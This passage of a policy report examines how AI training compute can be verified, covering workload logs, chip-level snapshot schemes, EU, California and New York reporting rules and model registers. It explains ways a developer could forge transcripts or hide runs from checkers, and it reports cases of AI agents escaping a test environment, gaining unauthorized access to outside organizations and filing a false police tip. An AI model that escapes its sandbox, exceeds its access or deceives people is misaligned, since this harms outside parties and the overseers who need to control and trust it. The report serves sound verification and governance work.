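The largest figure for the rule's cost comes from the research firm SemiAnalysis, which had tracked $12.58 billion of AI cloud business delayed or cancelled by early December, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *SemiAnalysis* (2026). The rule was presumably meant to stop much of this business, so the figure is a poor measure of the cost of keeping records. American Action Forum's *AI Export Controls* objects more broadly that restricting remote access would probably slow AI development in the United States too.

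The paperwork is a smaller burden. *House Passes Remote Access Security Act* (Wise, 2026) said companies should expect to have to verify customers and document individual transactions if the bill became law. At the 2025 prices in MIRI's draft treaty, 760 H100s would cost about $24 million, and a thorough ownership search is cheap compared with that. The search is harder to justify for a provider with hundreds of small customers. A sensible compromise would be to do a basic ownership check on every customer and fully investigate only large customers and those with warning signs.

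Companies have a stronger case on legal uncertainty. In guidance dated May 31, 2026, the Bureau of Industry and Security (2026) told bona fide data-center operators that they did not have to stop ongoing use if they otherwise followed the rules. Less than six months later, some of them had 90 days to get a license. Morrison Foerster also says the rule makes "significant but contestable assertions" about the legality of earlier deployments that gave Chinese companies remote access.

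Companies may also struggle to get the rule explained, because the officials who will have to answer their questions may not know what the drafters intended. BIS said in its press release, *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), that the rule was "written by and at the direction of" the Treasury Department and the National Security Council. Stan (2026), in *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres*, quotes a fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations who had "never seen a BIS rule that was not written by BIS". The rule is interim, so BIS can still clarify it after the comment period. Until then, cautious operators will probably turn away some customers whom the rule allows.

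The risk to customers' privacy depends largely on what information providers share. *Near-Term Verification Methods* classes customer checks as non-invasive because they use public records and documents that companies already collect. It classes usage reports as relatively invasive. A rival who saw them could work out when a developer was training a new model, and sharing them among cloud providers would give competitors some of that information. The paper proposes limiting the reports to heavy users in high-risk countries. That would protect most customers, but a provider that has to add up what all its Chinese customers rent would still need to know who owns even the small ones, such as a customer renting eight chips.

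## Logs of what the chips were used for

A cloud provider can know who rents its chips without knowing what the customers use them for. Two customers that each rent 700 H100s for a year look alike in the ownership files, even if one runs a finished model and the other trains a new one using more than 10^25 FLOP, the EU's threshold. To tell them apart, a checker needs a workload log, a data center's record of which jobs ran on which chips, for how long and for whom.

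### A list of jobs or a full transcript

Scher and Thiergart describe two levels of log. The simpler one, a low-detail registry, lists each job's type (training or inference), model, project and size. An entry might read "training, Model B, 6,000 chips, June 3 to July 3". The registry shows how a company divides its chips among projects without revealing its code or data. If it covers every hour of every chip, a checker can test whether the totals add up, but can't use it to prove that any entry is true. Scher and Thiergart think a cheater could probably fake both the registry and the power readings meant to support it, because nobody reruns the jobs.

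The more detailed log is a registry of training transcripts. A transcript contains everything needed to repeat a training run: the data, the settings, the random seed and a series of checkpoints, which are saved copies of the model's weights (the numbers that training adjusts). A checker with a genuine transcript can establish practically anything about the run, including the model's design, its data and the amount of calculation. A leaked transcript would also give away the model itself, so Scher and Thiergart would keep transcripts encrypted except inside a data center that both sides trust.

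Saving transcripts is much easier than checking them. Scher and Thiergart estimated that a registry of transcripts would take less than a year to set up, while methods for repeating parts of the runs would take one to five years and a mutually trusted data center would take one to six. This is a reason to start saving transcripts early. Baker and colleagues point out that verifiers could analyze stored programs later with better tests, which might deter a cheater who can get past today's tests.

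### How Shavit's scheme works

A developer could also write a convincing transcript for a run that never happened. Shavit tries to prevent this by tying each transcript to traces left on the chips:

1. At random moments, a chip's firmware (its built-in control software) pauses the chip and copies the model weights in its memory to the owner's storage. It also computes a hash, a short fingerprint of the copy, and saves it where the owner can't change it. If the timing were predictable, the owner could swap in harmless weights just before each snapshot.
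2. The developer keeps a transcript of every training run and gives the checking party a hash of it.
3. Inspectors choose chips at random, confirm their serial numbers, look for tampering and read the stored hashes.
4. For each hash, the developer produces the matching weights and a transcript that accounts for them. This includes small jobs, because one chip holds only a fragment of a model, and a fragment doesn't show how large the run was.
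5. In a trusted cluster, the checking party picks some pairs of neighboring checkpoints. It starts from the first checkpoint in each pair, repeats the logged training steps and compares the result with the second. The segment passes if the difference is below a small tolerance.
6. The checking party then examines the transcript to see whether the run kept the rule, for example by adding up its FLOP.

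Inspectors need to check only a small share of the chips. Suppose an owner has 100,000 H100s and the limit is about 10^25 FLOP. Reaching that limit in 30 days takes at least 3,800 of the chips, even at full speed. If each chip saves a snapshot about every ten days, about 95 percent of those 3,800 will hold one from the run. By the sampling formula used earlier for registry entries, inspecting a little over 60 random chips a month, or about 770 a year, gives a 90 percent chance of finding at least one snapshot from the run. The 90 percent figure applies only to runs of at least twice the limit, because a snapshot from the first 10^25 FLOP doesn't show that the run broke the limit. At the 10^24 FLOP limit in MIRI's draft treaty, the same owner would face about ten times as many inspections.

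The firmware can't easily distinguish AI training from other heavy computing, such as climate modeling. Shavit accepts that some chips would have to be exempt until someone solves this problem, and the scheme provides no evidence about those chips.

### Computations that do not repeat exactly

The scheme repeats short segments partly because repeating a whole run would take as much compute as the original training. A repeated run also has no single correct result to match if the starting weights are unknown. *SciCheck* (2026) notes that two honest runs from different random starting points produce different, equally valid models, while rerunning a few steps from a known checkpoint with known data gives almost exactly the same result.

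Repeating a computation may not give exactly the same answer, because computers round as they add, so the order of the additions can change the result. *Hawkeye* (Badash, Boneh and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in a 16-bit number format whose largest value is 65,504. Adding 65,504 and −65,504 and then 1 gives 1. But if the computer starts with −65,504 + 1, it can't represent −65,503 and rounds it back to −65,504, so the final answer is 0. Different GPUs add in different orders. In another example from the paper, the same short calculation gave 0 on an Nvidia L40S and 0.0020 on an A100. The order can also vary on a single machine. *DiFR* (2025) explains that during inference it often depends on how many requests the server is handling.

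These differences grow as training continues, so the checking party has to allow some tolerance, which a cheater can exploit. Srivastava, Arora and Boneh (2024), in *Optimistic Verifiable Training by Controlling Hardware Nondeterminism*, report that other researchers had forged proofs that relied on comparing weights. In their method, the developer trains at higher precision, rounds the results regularly and logs which way the close cases were rounded, so that an auditor can round them the same way. The method gave identical results on three types of GPU, but the larger of the two models tested, GPT-2, had only 117 million parameters.

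Badash and colleagues worked out how Nvidia's chips round and add, then reproduced their matrix multiplications, the main operation in training, bit for bit on an ordinary processor. The developer doesn't have to change anything. The auditor only needs to know which GPU did the work, so a workload log should record the exact chip model. A large run also combines results from thousands of chips, and the order of those additions can vary.

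Whether exact repetition is practical for frontier models depends partly on the hardware. *OVIG* (2026) calls exact repetition difficult to deploy in training that developers have optimized for speed. But Baker and colleagues note that Google DeepMind trained its first Gemini models on fully deterministic infrastructure, using Google's own TPUs. They also think developers can make inference exactly repeatable, for example by recording random seeds, repeating whole batches of requests and using whole-number arithmetic.

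A cryptographic proof of correct training would make it unnecessary to repeat any of the training, but producing one is still far too slow. Srivastava and colleagues cite a system that took 22 minutes to prove one training step on 16 examples with a fairly small network.

### Transcripts designed to deceive

Even if training runs could be repeated exactly, a cheater could join pieces of different runs into one transcript, and everything except the joins would repeat correctly. A checker who repeats 20 random segments of a 1,000-segment transcript has only a 2 percent chance of finding a single false join. *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data* (2023) combines a few repeated segments with tests that take little compute and can be run on every segment, such as looking for odd jumps in the model's error rate or in how far the weights moved. Another test is whether each checkpoint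 has "memorized" the data it was supposedly just trained on.

The training code itself may be designed to deceive. Baker and colleagues describe code that appears to train a model but copies in finished weights hidden in the data. Rerunning this code would give exactly the same result, so a rerun would not expose the deception. They suggest checking that the code has the normal structure of a training program.

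Randomizing the order of the data defeats many of these tricks, because a forger can no longer arrange the data to produce a chosen result. But this doesn't work for reinforcement learning in which the model generates its own data during training.

Baker and colleagues say the defenses have had only limited testing and that new attacks remain possible. Shavit also sets a harder standard than most earlier research, since a government might spend more on faking a transcript than it spent on the original run. The checking party has one advantage, because the developer must commit to a transcript without knowing which tests it will face. For now, repeating segments of a run is a good check on a company that cuts corners, but a weaker one on a state that has prepared its forgery carefully.

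### Balancing the operations

A log of genuine jobs may still leave some out. To find out, the checker can compare the logged work with what the data center could have done, much as the chip balance compares expected and counted chips. The available operations come from the same formula as training compute: chips × peak speed × utilization (the share of peak speed achieved) × time. Take 10,000 chips with a peak of 10^15 FLOP per second, about the speed of an H100 in 16-bit arithmetic, running at 40 percent utilization for 90 days (7,776,000 seconds):

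10,000 × 10^15 × 0.40 × 7,776,000 ≈ 3.1 × 10^25 FLOP

If the logged jobs total 2.2 × 10^25, about 0.9 × 10^25 is unexplained. But that figure depends heavily on the utilization:

| Utilization | Operations available | Logged jobs | Unexplained |
|---|---|---|---|
| 35% | 2.7 × 10^25 | 2.2 × 10^25 | 0.5 × 10^25 |
| 40% | 3.1 × 10^25 | 2.2 × 10^25 | 0.9 × 10^25 |
| 45% | 3.5 × 10^25 | 2.2 × 10^25 | 1.3 × 10^25 |

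The EU's threshold of 10^25 falls inside this range, so the checker can't tell whether the gap is big enough to hide a run that the developer should have reported. The gap disappears at about 28 percent utilization, which gives a cheater a good reason to claim that its chips ran inefficiently. That claim might be true, since utilization varies from below 1 percent to around 90 percent depending on the job, the hardware and the software, according to Baker and colleagues.

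Chips also repeat some calculations during training to save memory. Scher and Thiergart give the example of a run declared as 10^25 FLOP that actually took 1.5 × 10^25. If the logged jobs in the table repeated about 40 percent of their operations, the chips would have performed 3.1 × 10^25, which would account for all the computation expected at 40 percent utilization. The log should therefore record whether it counts the operations the model required or those the chips performed. It should also record the number format, since an H100 can do about twice as many 8-bit operations as 16-bit ones.

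Counting chip-hours avoids some of this uncertainty, because they are easier to meter and the industry already uses them for billing. The 10,000 chips had 21.6 million chip-hours available. If the logged jobs ran at 40 percent utilization, they needed about 15.3 million, which leaves 6.3 million to explain. An operator could account for these by showing that the chips were switched off. Baker and colleagues suggest assuming that declared jobs ran efficiently, so that a cheater gains nothing by exaggerating its waste. An honest operator with slow software would then have a gap to explain, so Baker and colleagues also propose offering such operators technical help.

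Even a perfect power meter could miss a large amount of hidden work. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?*, used measurements on A100s to calculate how much. In the worst case, it was 116 percent of the machine's declared capacity. The figure can exceed 100 percent because hidden work may use a faster number format than declared work. When the checker could also repeat the declared work, under the strictest conditions they considered, the figure fell to 5.9 percent. If 5.9 percent applied to the 10,000 chips above, the hidden work would come to about 0.5 × 10^25 FLOP, which is below the EU's threshold but well above the limit in MIRI's draft treaty.

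Electrical readings can't always show what undeclared work a GPU did. *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (2026) tested a detector that compares a GPU's current with its declared job. Hidden training, honest training and non-AI work all received similar scores, so an alarm meant only that the GPU had done something other than its declared job. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* instead proposes that the checking party hash and timestamp all data entering and leaving a data center, so that it can later ask the operator to show that the declared jobs match that traffic.

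### One large run recorded as several small ones

A developer can also hide a violation in a balanced log if the rule limits each run separately. If the limit is 10^25 FLOP, for example, a developer could log a run of 2.4 × 10^25 FLOP as three jobs of 0.8 × 10^25. Every operation would be in the log, but each job would be under the limit. Scher and Thiergart consider this a key weakness of the low-detail registry, especially when a government controls all the supposedly separate customers.

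When a developer splits a training run into consecutive jobs, each job starts with the weights the last one produced, so the log needs hashes of every job's starting and final weights. If one job's starting hash matches another's final hash, the checker adds their FLOP. Shavit would also require every new model to start from random weights generated from a short seed by a known formula. The checker could then regenerate the starting weights and confirm that no earlier training went into them. Developers often have good reasons to continue training an existing model, so the rule needs a way to count that work.

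Jobs can also run side by side and exchange updates. To detect this, the log should identify the chips and sites each job used, with exact times, and someone should measure the traffic between them. Scher and Thiergart favor limiting that traffic physically. Chips would be placed in groups of perhaps 128, with fast connections inside each group and slow ones to everything else. The slow connections could carry text answers to users, but not the constant updates that ordinary large-scale training requires. Inspectors could check the cables and cameras without seeing any code. However, the limits could interfere with legitimate image and video services, and better methods of distributed training might eventually get around them.

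### What data centers log today

Besides customers' identities, cloud providers' billing and operating records already cover the type of hardware, chip-hours, network layout, power draw and bandwidth use, as *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* notes. Verification would need more:

| Question | What providers commonly log | What a checker would also need |
|---|---|---|
| Which chips did the work? | Type and number of chips allocated | The identifier of each chip |
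| For how long? | Chip-hours billed | Start and end times, and a record of idle chips |
| How much calculation? | Utilization or power readings, where available | Operation counts that the owner can't alter, with the number format |
| For whom? | The customer's account | The customer's ultimate parent and the project |
| Which model? | Not needed for billing | Hashes of the starting and final weights |
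| How could someone repeat it? | Not needed for billing | A training transcript |

*Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* proposes letting a provider without utilization readings multiply its billed hours by a default rate, but this makes the balance uncertain again. Billed hours can also help show whether jobs are missing from the logs, but a company that trains models in its own data center may have no bills to compare.

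H100s already have counters for floating-point operations, but engineers designed them for debugging, and a chip's owner might be able to interfere with them. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* cites an estimate that secure counters would take 18 months to four years to develop and another four years to become widespread.

Software can also guess what a job was from its power and network use. In one test with cooperative users, classifiers identified AI training with 95 percent accuracy. But Kimpson and colleagues cite newer work in which such classifiers became less accurate when users disguised their jobs.

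### How long to keep the logs

A list of jobs takes up almost no space, so operators could keep it for the five years that US export rules generally require for transaction records. Transcripts are much larger. Shavit expects each checkpoint to take up terabytes and would have the developer store the checkpoints until inspectors have checked them. The checking party would hold only hashes, which let it detect later changes.

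Suppose a developer trains a model on 10,000 H100 chips for 90 days and saves a 10-terabyte checkpoint every hour. The 2,160 checkpoints would take up 21,600 terabytes. At the prices Baker and colleagues use, $90 for a two-terabyte drive and $2 an hour for an H100, the drives would cost about $1 million and the computing about $43 million, so storage would add roughly 2 percent. The developer could save checkpoints less often, but the checking party would then have to repeat longer segments, in which rounding differences have more time to grow.

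How long developers must keep transcripts depends on how quickly inspectors work. Shavit's sampling figures are based on inspectors catching a run within 30 days of its end, so deleting a transcript before then would defeat the scheme. Keeping transcripts for years would let inspectors apply better tests later, but would also give thieves more time to steal them.

For inference, the problem is privacy, because users' prompts may contain medical records or state secrets. Baker and colleagues estimate that storing the prompts would add at most about 0.01 percent to the cost of processing them. To protect privacy, they suggest keeping prompts for perhaps only a few days if nothing looks wrong, or keeping just a random sample, which the checker would choose from hashes without seeing the prompts. Some AI companies already let customers opt for "zero data retention". Large customers with that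 option could keep their own copies and produce them on request, though the checker would then depend on the customers' records as well as the provider's.

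## Reports that AI developers file with governments

Developers mostly keep their logs to themselves and send governments reports based on them. Several laws use training compute to decide which developers must report, but each developer calculates its own total. If that total is just under the legal threshold, the regulator may never receive a report to check.

### One notification under the EU AI Act

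The EU AI Act has the most detailed rules. It presumes that a model above its 10^25 FLOP threshold poses "systemic risk", meaning that it could do serious harm across the EU market. Developers send notifications of such models to the European Commission's AI Office, which supervises general-purpose models.

Suppose a developer trains a language model on 4,000 H100s for 60 days. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025) offer two ways to estimate the compute. The first is the hardware formula used earlier. At a peak of 10^15 FLOP per second and 40 percent utilization, it gives

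4,000 × 5,184,000 seconds × 10^15 × 0.40 ≈ 8.3 × 10^24 FLOP

The second method estimates compute from the model's size and the amount of training data. Training a large language model of the standard "dense" design takes about six operations per parameter for each token (a word or piece of a word) in the training data. If this model has 100 billion parameters and was trained on 13 trillion tokens, the total is 6 × 10^11 × 1.3 × 10^13, or 7.8 × 10^24 FLOP. The two methods' results differ by about 6 percent. Both methods are harder to apply to more complex designs, and Erben and colleagues see a need for standard methods.

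Both figures are below the threshold, but the first training run is only part of what counts. The guidelines tell developers to include, as a general rule, all compute that contributes to the model's capabilities:

| Work | FLOP | Does it count? |
|---|---|---|
| Pre-training | 8.3 × 10^24 | Yes |
| Generating private synthetic training data, including samples later thrown away | 1.0 × 10^24 | Yes |
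| Fine-tuning and reinforcement learning | 2.0 × 10^24 | Yes |
| Failed experiments | 2.0 × 10^24 | No |
| Safety tests | 0.3 × 10^24 | No |
| Total that counts | 11.3 × 10^24 | |

The total is 1.13 × 10^25, so the developer has to notify the Commission.

Developers may also leave out calculations that the chips repeat to save memory. A more doubtful exclusion is for distillation, in which a small model learns from a larger one's outputs. The compute that trained the larger model doesn't count toward the smaller one's total, so a distilled model could be very capable and still fall below the threshold. The Commission can designate such a model as a systemic risk anyway.

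Developers may use any method they judge accurate to within 30 percent. A developer that estimates 0.8 × 10^25 could have used as much as 1.04 × 10^25 within that margin, so some models just over the threshold will probably go unreported even if every developer is honest. Developers are expected to document their assumptions, so the AI Office can at least examine those later.

### The deadline and the documents

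Article 52 of the AI Act gives the developer two weeks to file after the model meets the threshold or after "it becomes known that it will be met". Developers usually know before the model meets the threshold. Recital 112 of the Act, reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, explains that they allocate compute in advance and so can know the total before training ends.

Suppose the developer in the example had planned only the first two items in the table, which come to 9.3 × 10^24 FLOP. On June 10 its managers approve the reinforcement learning that will take the total past 10^25. The notification is due by June 24, even if the work runs until August. A workload log that records when someone approved each job would help the AI Office tell whether a notification was late.

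The notification must include the information needed to show that the model meets the threshold. The developer can also argue that the model poses no systemic risk despite its size, for example because it is much less capable than the leading models. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, if the Commission accepts the argument, the extra duties end when it informs the developer. If it rejects the argument, the duties apply from the moment the model met the threshold.

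Developers submit documents through EU SEND, a secure online platform. The European Commission's *Guidelines for providers of general-purpose AI models* page lists what belongs there:

- notifications that a model has met the threshold
- requests to reassess a model that the Commission has designated, which developers can make after six months at the earliest
- reports of serious incidents
- safety frameworks and model reports from companies that signed the voluntary Code of Practice
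- explanations from companies that didn't sign of how they will comply instead

Developers must also maintain technical documentation on the model's design, training process, data, computing resources and energy use, but they give it to the AI Office only on request. The AI Office therefore starts with a compute total and an explanation, but no workload log, and must decide whether to request the supporting evidence.

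Developers of smaller general-purpose models have to keep documentation but don't have to notify anyone. The Commission generally treats a model as "general-purpose" if it took more than 10^23 FLOP to train and can generate language, or images or video from text. A company that modifies someone else's model takes on a developer's duties only if the modification uses more than a third of the original training compute.

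The European Commission describes the 10^25 threshold as "currently under review". *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (Bertuzzi, 2026) reported in April that tens of models were likely to pass the threshold within months, and that experts and EU governments had urged an update. Raising it would let the AI Office concentrate on fewer models, but developers would no longer have to report models that fall between the old and new thresholds.

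### What the Commission has done with its powers

The reporting duties began in August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them until August 2, 2026. It can now demand information, test models, order a developer to reduce a risk, and restrict or recall a model. The tests can include access to source code, according to Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* Fines can reach 3 percent of a company's worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Models that were on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply.

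The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on August 24, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. *Bruselas manda sus primeras cartas del AI Act* (TIC's en la Web, 2026) reports that more than 30 developers received them. The questions covered cybersecurity, safety and copyright, and developers of systemic-risk models received additional questions.

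AI systems from two of the companies had already caused security incidents over the summer. An OpenAI agent escaped its test environment and hacked the AI platform Hugging Face, and an Anthropic model gained unauthorized access to three outside organizations. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), citing Euronews, says the AI Office questioned both companies because it found the documents they had volunteered insufficient. Legal experts disagree about whether the Act covers these incidents. KIberblick's *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* (2026) reports that a Commission spokesman said in September that the Commission could recall models "in extreme cases".

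According to *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026), by November the Commission had asked both companies for further information, including how many incidents had happened, where they had affected the EU, and what the companies had changed in response. The request for a count suggests that the earlier filings did not give the Commission complete information.

Information requests under the Act can help check whether a developer has left something out, but the answers come from the same developer. The power to make these requests is aimed at the company that made the model, not the cloud provider that rented out the chips. Testing a model can show that it is more capable than its developer admitted, but not how much compute went into it.

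Three civil society groups make a similar criticism in an open letter, which Uuk summarizes. They point out that the Act's most demanding duties depend on what developers declare about themselves, and urge the EU to build the capacity to verify claims about compute. The AI Office has opened other sources of evidence, including a whistleblower tool and a channel for companies that build on others' models. If a developer reported a model at 0.9 × 10^25 FLOP, a whistleblower who had seen its chip bookings could be especially useful.

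The European Commission's *The Commissions' enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations* calls informal talks, or "technical compliance dialogues", the first tool of choice. It says the AI Office has been receiving information from developers since 2025 but doesn't give the number of notifications. Article 52 of the AI Act requires the Commission to publish an up-to-date list of systemic-risk models while protecting trade secrets. If the list were published in full, outside researchers could compare it with their own estimates of training compute and point out models that seem to be missing.

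### California and New York

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, usually called SB 53, took effect on January 1, 2026. It covers models trained with more than 10^26 operations, counting any later fine-tuning. The developer in the example would need almost two years on its 4,000 chips to reach that number. New York's governor signed a similar law, the RAISE Act, in December 2025. Amendments in March 2026 brought it closer to California's, and it takes effect on January 1, 2027.

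| | EU AI Act | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act, as amended |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger | More than 10^25 FLOP, or designation by the Commission | More than 10^26 operations; most duties apply only to developers with over $500 million in annual revenue | More than 10^26 operations and over $500 million in annual revenue |
| Notice of a new model | Within two weeks | None; the developer publishes a report when it releases the model | None; the developer publishes a report when it releases the model |
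| Deadline for incidents | "Without undue delay"; 2 to 15 days under the Code of Practice, depending on the harm | 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | 72 hours |
| Recipient | AI Office | Office of Emergency Services | A new office in the Department of Financial Services |
| What the public sees | A list of systemic-risk models | Safety frameworks, model reports and, from 2027, anonymized annual summaries of incidents | Safety frameworks and model reports |
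| Maximum fine | 3 percent of turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |

The most important difference, shown in the second row, is that crossing the threshold itself triggers a report in the EU, often before training has finished. In California, a company can train a model far above the threshold and use it internally for months without announcing that it exists. SB 53 partly makes up for this by requiring large developers to send the Office of Emergency Services summaries, by default every three months, of any assessments of catastrophic risk from using their models internally. However, these summaries are not lists of the models or of the compute used to train them.

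The fines also differ greatly. For a company with $20 billion in annual revenue, a fine of 3 percent is $600 million, while California can fine a company at most $1 million per violation. SB 53 probably relies more on publicity and whistleblower protections than on fines. It also bans materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, so a careless report can be a violation.

The EU's and California's rules on incident reporting do not require developers to report near misses, and they have no way to add up related incidents that are each too small to report. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues, 2026) summarizes the comparison of the two laws in which Gomez and colleagues found these gaps. A developer might not have to report any of ten minor break-ins by the same model, even though together they could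 be a clearer warning than one serious accident.

Federal preemption is the main threat to the state laws. In July 2025 the US Senate voted 99 to 1 to drop a proposed moratorium on state AI regulation. That December the president ordered the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. An executive order cannot cancel a state law by itself, so preemption would take an act of Congress or a court ruling. SB 53 allows California to accept a federal incident report in place of a state one if the federal rules are at least as strict.

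### The federal rules that lapsed

The United States briefly required AI developers to report to the federal government. President Biden's executive order of October 2023 told the Commerce Department to collect reports from companies that were training, or planning to train, models with more than 10^26 operations. The companies had to describe their training plans, how they protected model weights and the results of safety tests. In January 2024 the White House said that Commerce had begun to require this information.

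The order also required anyone who acquired or possessed a cluster capable of more than 10^20 operations a second to report its location and total computing power. About 100,000 H100s reach that threshold at their peak 16-bit speed. Running at half that speed, they could finish a 10^26 FLOP run in about 23 days.

In September 2024, BIS proposed making these reports quarterly. A company would have had to report if it expected to cross either threshold within the next six months. President Trump revoked the executive order on January 20, 2025, and BIS never finalized the proposal.

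The hardware reports were arguably the bigger loss. A regulator with both kinds of report could have asked why a company with 100,000 chips had declared no large training run. Neither the AI Act nor SB 53 requires developers to report their clusters. The data that exporters and data centers now collect under US export rules mostly covers foreign customers, so it doesn't fill this gap.

### Registers of algorithms and models

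China bases its filing requirement on a service's potential influence on the public, not on its compute. Since March 2022, companies whose recommendation algorithms could shape public opinion or mobilize people have had to file with the Cyberspace Administration of China within ten working days of launch. Each filing describes the algorithm's type and use and includes a self-assessment. The agency publishes part of each filing. Rules that took effect in August 2023 extended the requirement to generative AI services with similar influence and added a security assessment, which companies in practice complete before launch. By the end of March 2025, the agency had listed 346 generative AI services.

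This gives the Chinese public a list of approved services and officials a chance to object before launch. But the generative AI rules apply only to services for the public in China, so a company that trained a very large model and used it only internally would have nothing to file. The list therefore provides little information about who is doing the largest training runs.

The EU is building a database of "high-risk" AI systems, such as those used in hiring or to decide on public benefits. It will list individual systems but won't record training compute. Police, migration and border-control systems will go in a section closed to the public. Regulation 2026/1744 postponed the EU's high-risk rules, as *The 47 recitals of the Digital Omnibus on AI* explains. For example, the requirement that some organizations assess a system's effect on fundamental rights before using it now applies from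 December 2, 2027, according to Uuk. Because of the postponement, the database is likely to stay sparse for at least a year.

Germany's existing registers show what can go wrong. *Are Algorithm Registers Transparent?* (Peljto, Heilmann and Cerrato, June 2026) audited the two main ones. MaKI covers AI in public administration and described 115 active systems in May 2026. Plattform Lernende Systeme showcases AI projects from research and industry and had 1,305 entries.

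The researchers turned the goals of a detailed 2025 proposal for a national register into checklists. They compared each item with what an outsider could see on the two sites and marked it "yes", "no", "partially" or "no access". They used "no access" for things they could not judge from outside, such as security and internal quality checks.

Both registers covered basic facts, such as a system's purpose, fairly well, but covered risk badly. MaKI has fields for data-protection impact assessments, but they were empty for every system the researchers analyzed, with no explanation. Participation is voluntary, and neither register listed any systems from the federal police agencies, despite credible reports of AI use in law enforcement. The researchers also couldn't tell whether either register kept old versions of its entries.

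The study's checklists omit anything the original proposal overlooked, and its charts give a missing logo the same weight as a missing rights assessment. But empty fields are easy to verify, and Dutch registers have similar gaps to the German ones. Peljto and colleagues cite research that found more than half of Dutch municipalities had registered nothing and only 5 percent of entries included a fundamental rights assessment. The same research found that filling in the forms made officials think harder about whether a system was justified, so even a sparse register can be useful inside an agency.

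*AI Model Registries* (McKernon, Glasser and colleagues, 2024) proposes a registry for models that resembles a chip registry. Developers would register each frontier model with their national government before releasing it, and confirm or update the entry twice a year. An entry would include the model's size, training compute, data, hardware, security and test results. The government would keep sensitive information confidential and would not need to approve the model.

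The proposal's best idea is an enforcement measure: besides fining developers, governments would require anyone using a frontier model to check that it was registered. A developer that failed to register would risk losing its customers, and thousands of businesses would have a reason to look for missing entries. This would not work for models without outside customers, though, and the leading developers have stronger models than the ones they sell. Registration would need to start with training, as the EU's notification does, to cover those unsold models.

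### How complete the reports are

Most governments have no reliable way to receive reports about AI incidents. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (Qiao, Zeng and Ó hÉigeartaigh, 2026), a November study for the World Internet Conference, graded 24 countries on 22 indicators using public information up to the end of August. Only about a quarter had "relatively stable arrangements" for reporting incidents and near misses. More than 40 percent had them for disclosure and record-keeping, and a similar share had them for independent verification. The grades describe arrangements on paper, so they don't show how many reports governments receive or whether anyone reads them.

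Schwab and colleagues found a similar result when they examined individual legal provisions in 20 jurisdictions without a frontier developer, including the EU. Only 22 percent of the provisions were in binding law. Incident reports mostly went through channels that governments had built for other purposes, so the duty to report usually fell on companies that use AI rather than those that develop the models. None of the jurisdictions outside the EU legally required developers to evaluate their models.

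Outside reviewers have found even developers' detailed published reports incomplete. METR, an organization that evaluates AI models, reviewed part of an Anthropic risk report in October 2026. The report claimed that, as of July, the risk of catastrophic harm from Anthropic's models acting against their developers' intentions was low. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, METR agreed that the risk was probably low, but mainly because the models' abilities were limited. It called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and was not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk.

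METR also saw examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public version. These examples led METR to think that the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. A regulator that read only the published version would have had too favorable a view, even if every sentence in it was true. This is a strong argument for letting someone outside the company see the material behind a report.

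Companies also can't report incidents they haven't noticed. In July 2026, Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5 submitted a false tip about an unsolved murder to a Philadelphia police website. The police system marked it as spam, and no harm seems to have followed. But Anthropic took two months to detect and report it, a delay the police called "unacceptable", according to Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026).

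The false tip would probably not count as a reportable incident under SB 53, which mainly covers deaths, injuries and catastrophic risks. Even if it did, the delay might not have broken the law, because California's 15 days start when the developer discovers the incident. A company with poor monitoring can therefore meet every deadline while reporting incidents months after they happen. Regulators could reduce this problem by requiring each report to give two dates, one for the incident and one for its discovery, as a good chip registry does for sales. A company that regularly discovered incidents two months late would then have to explain how it looks for them.

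## Making records hard to alter and safe to share

METR's doubts about Anthropic's monitoring came partly from examples that Anthropic showed it but not the public. Few companies would give a foreign government that kind of access. The checking party wants complete, unaltered records, while the declaring party wants to protect its model weights, its customers' data and sometimes military secrets. The checking party also has secrets, such as test questions that a developer could train a model on if it received them. *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation* (Bucknall, Trager and Osborne, 2025) calls the problem of protecting both sides "mutual privacy".

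Cryptography can ease this conflict. A company can lock in the contents of a record before anyone else reads it, and a computer can check a secret record and release only the result.

### Commitments, signatures and timestamps

A hash function turns a file of any length into a short string called a hash, which is 32 bytes long for the widely used SHA-256. The same file always gives the same hash, and changing one digit gives a completely different one. A forger working by trial and error would need about 2^128 attempts to find two files with the same 32-byte hash.

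This makes a hash commitment possible. Suppose a company hashes its June workload log and gives the hash to a regulator on July 1. In December the regulator asks for the log, hashes it and compares the result with the hash it received in July. If the company has changed even one start time since then, the hashes won't match.

A plain hash can give away a short record, though. If the record is just a chip count below one million, the regulator can hash every number from 0 to 999,999 in seconds and see which one matches. The company should therefore add a long random number to the record before hashing it, and reveal both later.

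A digital signature shows which company made a commitment. The company signs the record with a private key, and anyone with the matching public key can check the signature. The company can't later deny sending the record unless it claims that someone stole the key.

A trusted timestamp proves that a record existed by a certain time. An independent service creates it by signing the record's hash together with the time. To prove that the commitment is not older than it seems, the company can include a number that nobody could have known earlier. If it includes Tuesday's lottery numbers and gets a timestamp on Wednesday, it must have made the commitment after the draw and before the timestamp, although the log itself could be older.

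### Proving that one record belongs to a set

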